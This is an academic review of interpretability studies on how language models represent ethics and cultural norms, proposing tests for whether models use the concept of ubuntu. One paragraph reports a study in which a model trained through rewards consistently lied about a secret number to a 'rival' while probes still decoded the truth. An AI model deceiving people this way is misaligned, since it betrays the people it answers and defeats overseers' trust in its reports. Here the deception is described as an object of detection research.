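Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, proposed that models misjudge other cultures' norms because they represent right and wrong in a way that conflicts with those norms. They used one-sentence descriptions of acts from the ETHICS benchmark, which people in the United States, Canada and Great Britain had labelled as right or wrong. For each of 12 models (six base models and their instruction-trained versions), they trained a logistic regression to predict these labels from the activation at the last token of each description, and took its weights as the model's ethics direction.

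Their cultural scenarios came from NormAd, a benchmark of short stories about everyday conduct in 75 countries. In one story, Emily gives a friend flowers using both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon. The model had to answer yes or no to whether the act was socially acceptable. For each of 1,818 scenarios, Ramezani and Xu measured the cosine between the model's activation and the ethics direction, which they call alignment. They also measured how strongly the model leaned towards the wrong answer:

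tendency to wrongly reject = log(p(no) / p(yes)), for acceptable acts

tendency to wrongly accept = log(p(yes) / p(no)), for unacceptable acts

In LLaMA-2 13B Instruct, the more an act's activation pointed in the ethics direction, the less the model tended to wrongly reject the act (correlation of −0.545) and the more it tended to wrongly accept it (0.588). The model was therefore more likely to approve of acts aligned with that direction, whether or not the culture in question does.

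The two correlations show nearly the same thing, because the second measure is the first with its sign reversed. In both, higher alignment goes with answering yes. The ethics direction therefore predicts the model's correct verdicts as well as its mistakes. It accounts for about 30% of the variation in verdicts on acceptable acts and 35% on unacceptable ones.

The pattern varied between models. In each cell below, the base model comes first and the instruction-trained one second:

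| Model | Accuracy of ethics direction | Correlation with wrongly rejecting | Correlation with wrongly accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 67% / 71% | −0.295 / −0.286 | 0.019 / −0.053 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 80% / 81% | −0.302 / −0.545 | 0.324 / 0.588 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 81% / 82% | −0.397 / −0.635 | 0.330 / 0.709 |
| Mistral 7B | 77% / 78% | −0.498 / −0.696 | 0.219 / 0.595 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 60% / 62% | −0.095 / 0.024 | −0.017 / −0.067 |
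| Gemma-2 9B | 62% / 68% | 0.045 / −0.274 | −0.027 / 0.147 |

The correlations were stronger after instruction training in four of the six pairs. Ramezani and Xu suggest that this training strengthens the model's representation of ethics and makes its judgments of cultural norms more rigid. A more mundane explanation is that instruction-trained models are better at answering with only yes or no, so their probabilities for the two words are less noisy.

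Gemma is the main exception, with almost no pattern in three of its four models. But the ethics direction also classified the ETHICS test statements poorly in Gemma. Both correlations were clear in all six models where the direction's accuracy was above 75%, but in only one of the other six, Gemma-2 9B Instruct. So the Gemma results may reflect a poorly identified ethics direction rather than more flexible judgments of other cultures.

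Alignment also differed by region. Among acceptable acts, those from North America, Europe and Central Asia were the most aligned with the ethics direction, and those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa the least. Acts from high-income countries were more aligned than acts from low-income ones. We would expect this pattern if an English-language standard disadvantaged other cultures' norms. The regression overstates the certainty of the pattern because it treated 943 acts, each processed by 12 models, as 11,316 separate observations. The stories' topics also differ between countries, which might explain some of the regional difference.

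### Ethics or general approval

To test whether the direction affects the model's answers, Ramezani and Xu added it to the activations of LLaMA-2 13B Instruct. Adding it in the middle layers made the model less likely to reject acceptable acts but more likely to accept unacceptable ones. The model's F1 score also improved, which they take as support for their hypothesis. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's yes answers that are right, with recall, the share of acceptable acts to which it answers yes.

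F1 is a misleading measure here because a model can raise it by answering yes more often, without using any information about culture. A model that answers yes to a random half of these acts has an F1 of about 0.51. Answering yes to a random 90% raises it to 0.66, and always answering yes raises it to 0.68. In the base version of LLaMA-2 7B, adding the direction raised F1 by 20%. The model started at 0.47, so even a rise of 20 percentage points would leave it at 0.67, slightly below a model that always answers yes.

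The intervention therefore shows that the direction can make a model more approving, but not that the approval has to do with ethics. Ramezani and Xu found similar correlations with a second kind of direction, which they optimised so that adding it makes the model answer "right" and subtracting it makes the model answer "wrong". This is a weak check, because any direction that shifts the answer from "wrong" to "right" meets that goal, even if it isn't specific to ethics.

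Removing the ethics direction would also be a more direct test of their hypothesis. If an English-language standard distorts a model's judgments, removal should make the model more accurate, especially about norms from the regions with the lowest alignment, a prediction that adding the direction can't test.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives good reason to take the general-approval explanation seriously. The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens, and five people checked what each difference was about. The final set had 80 moral pairs, 107 pairs about other standards (prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and the quality of evidence) and 40 descriptive pairs that don't concern anyone's conduct. In all 14 models they tested, adding a single direction shifted moral, other normative and descriptive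 judgments alike.

They also looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The heads that changed moral answers accounted for almost the same share of the total effect on the other normative pairs. Removing ten of these heads removed 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in ETHICS, the benchmark behind Ramezani and Xu's direction. Removing ten random heads removed only 1–3%.

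These models still represented which standard applied. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models' answers matched those of human raters 81–92% of the time. But removing information about the moral category weakened moral verdicts by only 2–11% in seven of the eight models tested this way. A model could similarly represent ubuntu as distinct from compassion and still judge both mainly through a shared representation of good and bad.

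Separating ethics from approval requires a second direction, built by the same method from matched pairs that have nothing to do with ethics, such as a well-made and a badly made chair. Researchers could then measure how far each cultural scenario extends along both directions and fit one regression:

log(p(yes) / p(no)) = a + b × ethics + c × approval

If *b* stays clearly above zero, the ethics direction predicts something that general approval does not. The researchers could also repeat the intervention using only the part of the ethics direction that is perpendicular to the approval direction. Two further questions would help to identify what a direction carries when they add it:

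| The direction carries | "Was that act unacceptable?" | "Is this chair well made?" |
|---|---|---|
| A preference for the word "yes" | More yes answers | More yes answers |
| General approval | Fewer yes answers | More yes answers |
| Ethics only | Fewer yes answers | No change |

Different kinds of good can also interfere with one another. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. The correlation between morality and grammar ratings was 0.05 for humans and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. That model gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. The influence ran mostly from morality to grammar. It appeared largely in open models, and disrupting the moral direction reduced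 it.

Their design would suit ubuntu well. Across the stories, writers could vary an act's kindness independently of how much it builds a shared identity. If kindness affects a model's ratings of ubuntu more than it affects ratings by people who know the concept, that would be evidence that the model treats ubuntu as closer to compassion than they do.

### Etiquette without a named country

Ramezani and Xu's prompts never named the country, so a model had no way to identify Emily's story as being about Lebanon. We should therefore expect its verdicts to follow some general standard of what is acceptable, even if it encodes each culture's norms very accurately.

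Naming the country in the prompt helps, but not completely. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of NormAd that also allows the answer "neither". A correct answer depends on whether a norm applies and whether the act conforms to it. When the prompt gave only a country, models were close to chance on the first question but well above chance on the second. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* reports that stating the cultural context in the prompt noticeably improved localised answers for most of the models it covers, with gaps of more than 10%.

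Stating the cultural context of the ubuntu stories conflicts with the need for name-free scenarios. One solution is to present each story twice, once without cultural context and once after a sentence such as "The people in this story live in rural KwaZulu-Natal". If the model's verdict changes in the right direction only with the added sentence, the model has relevant knowledge but does not apply it by default. The compassion stories need the same sentence, because otherwise it becomes a surface cue that marks the ubuntu stories.

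Ramezani and Xu have better evidence from CulturalBench, a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions do name the culture. When LLaMA-2 13B Instruct chose a wrong answer, that answer was on average about half a standard deviation more aligned with the ethics direction than the correct one. In eight of the 12 models, the difference had the same sign and was statistically significant, though usually smaller. The answers aren't yes or no, so a preference for the word "yes" can't explain the difference, but general approval still might. In one of their examples, the correct answer is that Polish people nod politely and avoid prolonged eye contact, while the model chose the friendlier-sounding answer that they smile warmly.

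Most of the norms in both benchmarks concern etiquette, such as greetings and table manners. Ramezani and Xu suggest also testing morally charged norms and building ethics directions from other cultures' judgments. For ubuntu, researchers could ask Zulu speakers to label a set of acts, then compare the resulting direction with the English-language one on cases where the two should disagree. Metz's list of judgments includes some of these cases, such as imposing a policy by majority vote when consensus was within reach. If a model's verdicts on those cases match the English-language direction even when the story's setting is clear, a dominant category is probably influencing them.

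The dominant category can also be a non-English one. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, found that Western models prioritised autonomy and Chinese models prioritised harmony. A Chinese model might therefore merge ubuntu with a Confucian idea of harmony instead of with compassion. That mistake would be hard to notice because Metz also uses the word "harmony" for his own account of ubuntu.

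### Mixing with a neighbouring culture

In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) studied cultural flattening, in which a model represents one culture through the characteristics of another. Their method, CultureScope, is unrelated to *CultureScope* (2025), a benchmark of cultural questions.

The method has three steps. The model first answers a question, such as where Greeks like to go on holiday in Greece, and the researchers add up its activations for the nouns and verbs in the answer. They then give the model a second prompt, which asks for a list of cultural items and ends in a placeholder. They replace the placeholder's activation with this sum, so that the model continues the list from it. For the answer "Zakynthos", the list included Santorini and Mykonos, but also Istanbul. Finally, they keep the items most similar to the original question.

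As a check, they added these items to the original prompts, and accuracy rose in all three models, for example from 48% to 55% in Llama-3.1 8B. The items therefore contain relevant information. But because the model has to put them into words, the method can't show whether two cultures are already mixed in the activations or become mixed only when the model chooses its words. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded (2026)*, which concerns mythology, attributes most flattening to the output step.

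The flattening score starts from how typical an item is of a culture. Suppose the researchers collect 1,000 items for each of 14 cultures, and "dumplings" appears 28 times in total. If it were equally common everywhere, it would appear twice per culture. For each culture, the score takes the excess over this expected count:

distinctiveness = (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose "dumplings" is expected to appear 2 times for each country. If it appears 12 times for China, its distinctiveness there is (12 − 2)² / 2 = 50. If it appears 4 times for South Korea, its distinctiveness there is 2. Items that appear less often than expected get 0. The score from China to South Korea is the sum of the Chinese distinctiveness values of all items that also have a value above 0 for South Korea. "Dumplings" therefore adds 50 to that score and 2 to the score from South Korea to China.

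The largest scores were often between countries that are geographically or culturally close, such as China and South Korea or Iran and Azerbaijan. These scores don't show whether the model is confusing two cultures or the cultures are really similar, because neighbouring cultures share foods, games and holidays. Comparing the model's overlap with the overlap in answers from people in the two countries would help. The problem is just as serious for ubuntu. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers it together with *hunhu*, a concept from the Shona people of Zimbabwe, so a model that represents the two similarly may be right to do so.

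Yu, Jeong and colleagues think Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia had low scores because the model has too little distinctive information about them, not because it flattened them less. This is very plausible, since the score is a sum and not a share. A well-documented culture with 100 distinctive items worth 10 points each, 20 of which also appear for its neighbour, would score 200. A little-documented culture with 10 such items, half of them shared, would score 50, although its overlap is 50% rather than 20%. Dividing each score by the culture's total distinctiveness would remove this effect, but the result would be noisy for cultures with so few items.

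Their multiple-choice test supports the same explanation. Each question offered the correct answer, the answer for a culture in the same region, and two answers from elsewhere. Llama-3.1 was right 43% of the time overall. It chose the regional neighbour's answer 20% of the time, slightly more than the average of 18% for each of the other two. For the least documented cultures, its accuracy fell to 37% and it no longer preferred the neighbour's answer. The preference also disappeared in Aya but not in Qwen2.5. A model that doesn't confuse a culture with its neighbour can therefore just be guessing. Before we interpret low overlap between ubuntu and compassion as distinctness, we should check that the model also gets clear ubuntu cases right.

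Flattening can also happen within a culture. *Aligned but Flattened (2026)* reports that as models become more aligned with a culture, their answers become less diverse and move towards majority preferences. Teaching a model more about South African values might then push its answers towards the popular idea of ubuntu as being nice, which Ramose and Praeg complain about, and away from the other accounts.

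### Neurons for cultures

If a model kept cultures separate, it might use different parts for different cultures. Two groups have looked for such parts among neurons, the individual numbers a layer computes before producing its update.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, collected texts for six cultures associated with English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on each culture's texts, converted these frequencies into shares *q* that add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

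entropy = −Σ q log q

A neuron that is equally active on tokens from all six cultures has the highest possible entropy, about 1.79. One that is active on 60% of Persian tokens and 1% of the tokens from each other culture has an entropy of about 0.40. The culture neurons were the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Language neurons were selected the same way, using Wikipedia. Removing them from the culture neurons left 56.7% of the culture neurons on average.

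Setting a culture's neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting texts from that culture but had little effect on its predictions of texts from other cultures. In Llama-3.1 8B, the culture neurons that were not also language neurons accounted for about 76% of the drop in performance. Namazifard and Galke conclude that culture is to a considerable extent separable from language.

The 1% cut-offs make that conclusion less secure, because a neuron that just misses the cut-off for language still counts as purely cultural. The culture texts included proverbs, survey statements and poems, while the language texts were encyclopedia articles, so some of the remaining neurons may respond to style. The study found no neurons common to all six cultures, which is unsurprising because such neurons would tend to have high entropy, and the method discards high-entropy neurons.

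A better way to separate the two is to ask about the same culture in different languages. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) did this with everyday questions. On average, eight models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia in Indonesian than in English. They had no such advantage on questions about Iran in Persian. A larger share of the neurons specialised for a language were active when the question's culture matched that language. Culture and language therefore seem to overlap considerably. Asking about ubuntu in Zulu might bring out more knowledge than asking in English, but only in a model that knows Zulu well enough.

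Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, selected neurons by their effect on answers instead of by how often they are active. For each neuron, they multiplied its value by the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes with that value. The product estimates how much that probability would fall if they set the neuron to zero, so they did not need to test millions of neurons one by one.

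The study scored each neuron on multiple-choice questions about food, work and sport in 16 countries and regions. It subtracted the neuron's score on the same prompts with the question deleted, which removes neurons that only help with the answer format. As a second control, it excluded neurons that scored highly on simple reading questions whose answer was a country's name.

Suppressing the remaining neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, greatly reduced accuracy on questions about topics that weren't used to select them. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell from 64% to 38% (guessing would give 25%), while suppressing random neurons left it at 64%. Gemma's accuracy on a test of general common sense fell only from 80% to 75%, but Llama-3.1 8B's fell from 77% to 52%, so the neurons were not specific to culture in every model. The effect on social norms and values was smaller. Gemma's accuracy on NormAd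 fell from 59% to 52%, and predictions of people's answers to a values survey became significantly worse in only three of the six models.

Yamamoto and colleagues then looked for neurons specific to one country. Suppressing the Mexico neurons damaged answers about Mexico most and answers about Spain second most. The strongest neuron for Iran also contributed to answers about Azerbaijan, and Yu, Jeong and colleagues had found the same pair with patching. This agreement is encouraging, but the two findings are not independent because both groups took their questions from the BLEnD benchmark. The pattern of related countries was less clear for NormAd, so there is little reason to expect neurons for ubuntu to overlap neatly with those for a neighbouring moral concept.

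In the two neuron studies, Namazifard and Galke found cultural neurons mostly in the upper layers, while Yamamoto and colleagues found them in the early and middle layers. When Yamamoto and colleagues tried Namazifard and Galke's method on Gemma 3 12B, they couldn't reproduce the results, and suppressing the neurons it selected barely changed the model's answers. They suspect that these neurons respond to typical word patterns. This would also explain why suppressing them makes a culture's texts harder to predict without making questions about the culture harder to answer. Zou, Jiao and Hu, in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, likewise argue that single neurons often mix cultural knowledge with word cues, and use sparse autoencoder features instead.

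Finding the neurons for South Africa would not identify the neurons for ubuntu. Even the strongest general culture neuron in Gemma contributed to the correct answer on only 29% of the questions, so these neurons seem to carry pieces of knowledge rather than a signal for a whole culture. To study ubuntu, researchers could score neurons on ubuntu scenarios, subtract their scores on matched compassion scenarios, and exclude those that respond to the word "ubuntu" or to South African names. If suppressing the remaining neurons damages verdicts about ubuntu much more than verdicts about compassion, the model handles the two concepts at least partly separately. If it damages both equally, the two concepts probably share the same neurons.

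This test requires a model that already judges ubuntu cases well. Yamamoto and colleagues give more weight to questions the model answers correctly with high confidence, so a concept the model has barely learned would produce weak and unstable scores. Researchers should therefore first check that the model's verdicts on ubuntu are clearly better than chance, including on cases where judging by compassion would give the wrong answer.

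## When a concept can be decoded but the model does not use it

A probe might detect ubuntu in nearly every story even if the model's judgments of those stories depend only on the concept of compassion. To test for this, we need to define exactly what it means for a model to use information.

### What counts as use

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns them into tests. A model's activations represent a concept if:

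- they carry information about the concept;
- the model uses this information to perform a task;
- an activation can, at least in principle, misrepresent the concept.

She regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept. If half of a set of stories show ubuntu, the label of a random story has one bit of uncertainty. If a probe's average loss on new stories is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the label. They may carry more, because a better probe might have a lower loss.

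To test whether a model uses a concept, an experimenter must change the model's activations so that every plausible probe for the concept becomes less certain, while probes for other concepts give nearly the same predictions as before. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information. Suppose a model gives "is" a 99% probability of following "the man with the children". If removing the information about singular and plural changed the prediction to 50% "is" and 50% "are", that would be good evidence of use. A switch to "was" would not be, because "is" and "was" are both singular.

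Nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other concept. Harding therefore treats her test as an ideal that experiments approximate, for example by training several probes and comparing the change with random changes of the same size.

Misrepresenting something is different from not representing it. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The model may be representing "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, an experimenter would change the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, then check whether the model classifies the sentence as grammatical.

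*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four similar conditions, which do not include misrepresentation. The information must enable robust behaviour related to the concept, but the behaviour need not be successful. Someone who always holds a map upside down is using the map, even though they reliably get lost. Similarly, a model could detect ubuntu and consistently count it against people, perhaps by treating it as favouritism. Its verdicts would be wrong by the standards of people who hold the concept, but it would still be using the information. Wrong answers alone therefore don't show that a model isn't using the information.

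### Where unused information comes from

Some of the information a probe can decode is copied from the input, because information from the original words stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), the prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned this through rewards lied to the rival every time, yet a probe trained on both situations still recovered the true number perfectly. Jayabahu points out that the probe may be reading a leftover copy of the prompt. The model must use the number somewhere to lie so reliably, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the probe is reading a copy that the model uses or one that the model ignores.

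Information can also be decodable because it is correlated with something else. When the model talks to an ally, the true number and the answer it should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations can't learn to distinguish them. In conversations with the rival, where the two are opposites, this probe had an AUC of 0.006, meaning it ranked almost every pair of cases in the wrong order. We would expect this if it had learned to detect the answer. The successful probe had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the two labels.

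A probe for ubuntu could likewise detect whether the model is about to express approval, unless the probe's training set includes stories in which one is present without the other, such as a story about a close and caring family that hides a relative's crime.

Yetman uses a map to show how common such correlations are. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock, but people who navigate with it use only the information about the streets. Likewise, a model that represents shared identity and good-will for other purposes would carry information about ubuntu, as Metz understands it, even if the model never combined the two.

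Finally, a layer can produce information that no later layer uses. A language model predicts the next token from the last layer's activation at the final token, so the last layer's activations at earlier tokens cannot affect that prediction. A researcher who averages the last layer's activations over a whole story is therefore probing mostly activations that cannot influence the model's next word, however accurate the probe is.

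### Counting objects in images

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found information that a probe can decode but the model does not use, as well as information that a probe barely detects but that changes the output. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in simple images. The network splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. An extra token called CLS collects information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that token.

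Researchers took an image with two objects and made a second version with one object removed. They then took the activation of a patch showing the remaining object in the two-object image and copied it into the same object's patch in the one-object image. Both patches showed the same object, so the copy should have made no difference if the activation encoded only that object. But when they copied it in the middle layers, the network's count changed from 1 to 2. The activation must have carried information about the rest of the image, although linear probes could not accurately read the count from such patches at that depth.

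In the final layers, probes read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches no longer changed the answer. Copying them after the last layer cannot change the answer, because the model computes the answer from the CLS token alone.

The CLS token itself passed 90% by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the network is still writing information from the patches into CLS. If so, it overwrites the experimenter's change. An intervention may therefore fail even when the model uses the information, because the model restores it from elsewhere.

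A rough signal about "more" or "fewer" would explain both the probe and intervention results in the middle layers. The probes had to identify the exact count from 1 to 10, while the intervention only had to push the answer from 1 towards 2. With more objects, copying often moved the count in the right direction but did not reach the right total. The experiment used one small vision model, so it doesn't show how often language models use information that probes decode poorly. But it does show that low probe accuracy for ubuntu wouldn't prove that the concept plays no role in the output.

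### Mythological figures from ten cultures

The largest study of the gap for cultural knowledge is *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*. The researchers took 27 roles from an index of folklore, such as the sun god or the one who steals fire, and listed who or what fills each role in ten traditions: Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian. They tested 18 open models with up to about 35 billion parameters.

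For the probes, each model received a sentence that named a figure and described its role without mentioning the culture. A linear classifier was trained to choose between the ten cultures using the model's activations, averaged over the name. For the free answers, each model received a culture and a role and was asked for the name in five different wordings. An answer counted as right if at least three wordings produced the expected name.

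On average, the probes were right 79% of the time and the free answers 26% of the time. Guessing would give a probe 10%, but a classifier that saw only the spelling of the names reached 60%. The best probe in each model was between 61% and 88% accurate, so in the weakest case it added almost nothing to spelling. The researchers combined the two outcomes for each figure in a table, shown here with the range of shares across the models:

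| | Model gives the right name | Model gives a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe identifies the culture** | "Preserved": 5–24% | "Decoding suppressed": 51–76% |
| **Probe picks another culture** | "Surface luck": at most 6% | "Representationally flat": 10–33% |

The "decoding suppressed" cell was the largest in every model. The researchers conclude that the models represent cultural distinctions but lose them when they answer.

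However, the size of this cell follows mostly from the two accuracies. If the probe is right 79% of the time and the answers are right 26% of the time, the probe must be right and the answer wrong in at least 53% of cases. Beyond that, the table shows only whether the models answered correctly more often when the probe was right. The average shares, 65% for "decoding suppressed" and 18% for "representationally flat", imply that the models gave the right name in roughly 18% of cases where the probe was right and 14% of cases where it was wrong. (These shares imply fewer right answers than the 26% above, so they probably come from a different scoring of the answers.) The difference is small, so what the probe detected seems to have had little to do with whether the model could answer.

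### Recognition and recall

Whether a probe can decode a concept might have little to do with whether the model uses it, because the probe is given the figure's name while the model has to produce it. Many people would recognise Väinämöinen as a Finnish name but could not say who stole fire in Finnish mythology, and we would not conclude that they know the answer and suppress it.

The probe and the question differ in input as well as difficulty. In the probe's sentence, the name comes first, so the activations at the name can't contain anything about the role that follows. The probe can therefore detect only what the model associates with the name. For Prometheus, who fills the same role in the Greek and the Roman list, it can't be right for both. When the model has to answer the question, the name isn't in the prompt. The probe shows that the model links Ukko with Finland when "Ukko" is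 in the input, but not that anything about Ukko is present in its activations when it fails to name the Finnish thunder god. By Harding's standard, we can ask whether the model uses the information only once we know that it is present while the model performs the task.

The researchers tried to answer part of this objection with a multiple-choice test. Each question listed ten names for the same role, one from each culture, and the model had to choose the name from a given culture. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, as it would for the probe. The models were right 67% of the time on average.

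Letting the model see the names reduces the gap between the probes and its answers from 53 percentage points to 12. The researchers emphasise the other 41 points, the difference between choosing a name and producing one, and attribute them to suppression when the model generates text. But choosing from a list is also recognition, so a difference between recognition and recall would also produce those 41 points. The control shows that the format of the task doesn't explain the whole gap, but it doesn't resolve the main objection.

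The models can use what they associate with a name. Gemma 4 31B chose the right name 95% of the time, although the best probe on its activations was only 69% accurate. In five of the 18 models, multiple-choice answers were more accurate than the probe, so it would be odd to describe their output as losing information that the activations contain.

Some of the free questions were also hard to answer as intended. The dataset lists Zeus as the Greek answer for "thunder-god's weapon", so a model that named the thunderbolt would be marked wrong. Models almost never got the role "transformation: man to bird" right. A list of ten names makes it much clearer what kind of answer is expected.

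Most wrong answers do not look like absorption by a dominant culture. The free-form answers were often refusals or plausible figures from the right tradition. When a model got all five wordings wrong, its answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, which looks more like guessing than a fixed substitute. The best evidence of absorption comes from the multiple-choice questions about Rome, where the Greek counterpart accounted for 49% of mistakes, compared with about 11% expected by chance.

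A fairer comparison would be to ask the model which mythology Ukko belongs to, which is the probe's task. To look for suppressed knowledge, researchers could record the activations at the end of the question about the Finnish thunder god and test whether a probe can distinguish Ukko from the other Finnish names. If the probe can do this but the model still gives a wrong name, the activations contained the information and the model did not use it.

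### Swapping activations and changing the language

The researchers also took the same question about two cultures, copied activations from the first version into the second, and checked whether the model came to prefer the name from the first culture. Copying had little effect in the early layers and the most effect late, typically about 89% of the way through the model. At that depth, copying led the median model to prefer the first culture's name in 75% of cases, 55 percentage points more than without copying.

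They read this as evidence that culture affects the output only late, well after a probe can detect it. But copying a whole activation near the end transfers almost everything the model has computed, including the name it is about to write, so we would expect a late peak whether or not the model used culture earlier. The test covered only 20 combinations of role and cultures, so a single case changes a rate by five percentage points.

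The results across languages are better evidence that models fail to use knowledge they have. The same questions were asked in a modern language connected with each tradition, such as Finnish, Hindi or Modern Greek. Whether a model got a question right correlated at 0.57 between two wordings in the same language, but only at 0.29 between wordings in different languages. Counting a figure as known if the model named it in either language raised the average from 26% to 34%. Most of this gain remained when the comparison was with the same number of questions in English alone. If a model names a figure in Finnish but not in English, it has the knowledge and fails to retrieve it in English. Naming a figure requires recall in either language, so the objection about recognition does not apply.

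English was better by four points on average. It helped most with Greek figures (24 points) and Egyptian ones (18 points), while results for Finnish and Chinese figures were slightly better in their own languages, by 6 and 7 points. These last two differences are barely larger than the four-point difference between two sets of English questions about Mesopotamia, which served as a control. Language models helped translate most of the questions, and no native speakers checked those translations.

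A study of ubuntu should therefore ask for verdicts in both Zulu and English before concluding that a model ignores the concept. It is uncertain how far the other results apply to ubuntu. None of the ten traditions is from sub-Saharan Africa, and naming a god requires recalling one fact. Applying ubuntu means judging a new case, without having to retrieve a rare name.

### Which features matter to the output

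Even if a model uses a direction, it may not use the parts of that direction that look most important. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was given factual statements and told to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98, using the model's activations at layer 20.

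The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking was by how closely a feature's direction matched the probe's, and the second was by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. This is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the two rankings still mostly disagree.

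They then removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped about 6%, and removing random features about 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the flips did not indicate that it had broken down.

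The contrast is smaller in the strictest test, in which Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and measured flips on the other half. The flip rates were 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for those found only in the probe's ranking and 1.0% for random ones. So features that only the probe ranks highly still have some effect on the output. Nearly all the flips were from "True" to "False", and the model's answers did not become more accurate. The shared features seem to push the model towards saying "True", which is not quite the same as using its knowledge of what is true.

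The ranking by direction works badly because it ignores how active each feature is. A feature's contribution is its agreement with the probe multiplied by its activity. A feature with an agreement of 0.9 contributes nothing if it is never active, while one with an agreement of 0.2 and an activity of 10 contributes 2. With a ranking that accounts for activity, 16 features were enough to flip 17.6% of answers.

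Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1%, so the model did use the information that the probe had found, despite what the study's title suggests. The study shows that we can't explain how a model uses a direction by looking up the features most similar to it. This is a problem for work on moral concepts, because Yu and colleagues looked up and labelled the features closest to each moral foundation's direction. If the feature closest to an ubuntu direction were about villages, for example, it might matter very little to the model's verdicts. All of these figures come from one model and one layer, so the effects may be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

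### A readable distinction that did not move decisions

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, come closer to a case of unused information. They studied the finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, and less after a loss they have realised by selling.

A direction was built from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was realised, using the difference in means at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The realised version scored higher along this direction in 91.1% of 756 new pairs. For prompts that asked the model to place a bet or choose an investment risk, the figure was 80.6%.

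The direction had little to do with the model's choices. Within pairs, differences along the direction were almost uncorrelated with differences in the amount wagered (0.072) or in the preference for risk (0.001). When Walsh and Barkett added the direction to the activations at different strengths, the median change was zero every time. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 Swiss francs, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, whether they pushed the model towards "realised" or towards "on paper". If the model used the direction to decide how much to wager, the two pushes should have had opposite effects.

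When asked directly whether each gain or loss was realised, the model was right only 52% of the time, which is about chance. Adding the direction changed its answers only a little. Some of these prompts accidentally contained the instruction twice, so the result is only a rough check, but it suggests that the model could not easily state the distinction, let alone base a bet on it.

The null result covers one layer, and the researchers changed only the last token's representation. This intervention would miss any use the model makes of the distinction at the words that describe the loss. Like Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan's failure to improve ethical accuracy by steering, the result is evidence only against the model using one direction in one place. The evidence would be stronger if erasing the information everywhere, as in amnesic probing, also left the wagers unchanged.

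### The four outcomes for ubuntu

The two-by-two table is more useful for ubuntu if the probe and the verdict come from the same run of the model. Suppose it reads this story:

> A village council wants to build a clinic on land where three families graze their cattle. The families object. Another evening of talks would probably bring everyone to agree, but the council takes a vote, wins it and starts to build.

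The question is whether the council decided in the right way. It did not according to Metz's account of ubuntu, because it could still have sought consensus. Someone who judges only by compassion might well approve, since sick people get treatment sooner. The researcher trains a probe on other stories to detect whether people's conduct fits ubuntu, then applies it to the activations just before the model answers. The story names neither ubuntu nor a culture, and the model doesn't have to recall a name, so this test avoids the problem with the mythology study.

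| | Model says the council should have kept talking | Model says the council decided well |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe: the conduct fails ubuntu** | The model may use the concept, or a related idea such as protecting minorities | The model may ignore the concept, or give compassion more weight |
| **Probe: the conduct fits ubuntu, or unsure** | The model may have guessed, or the probe may have missed the information | The model may lack the concept, or have misread the story |

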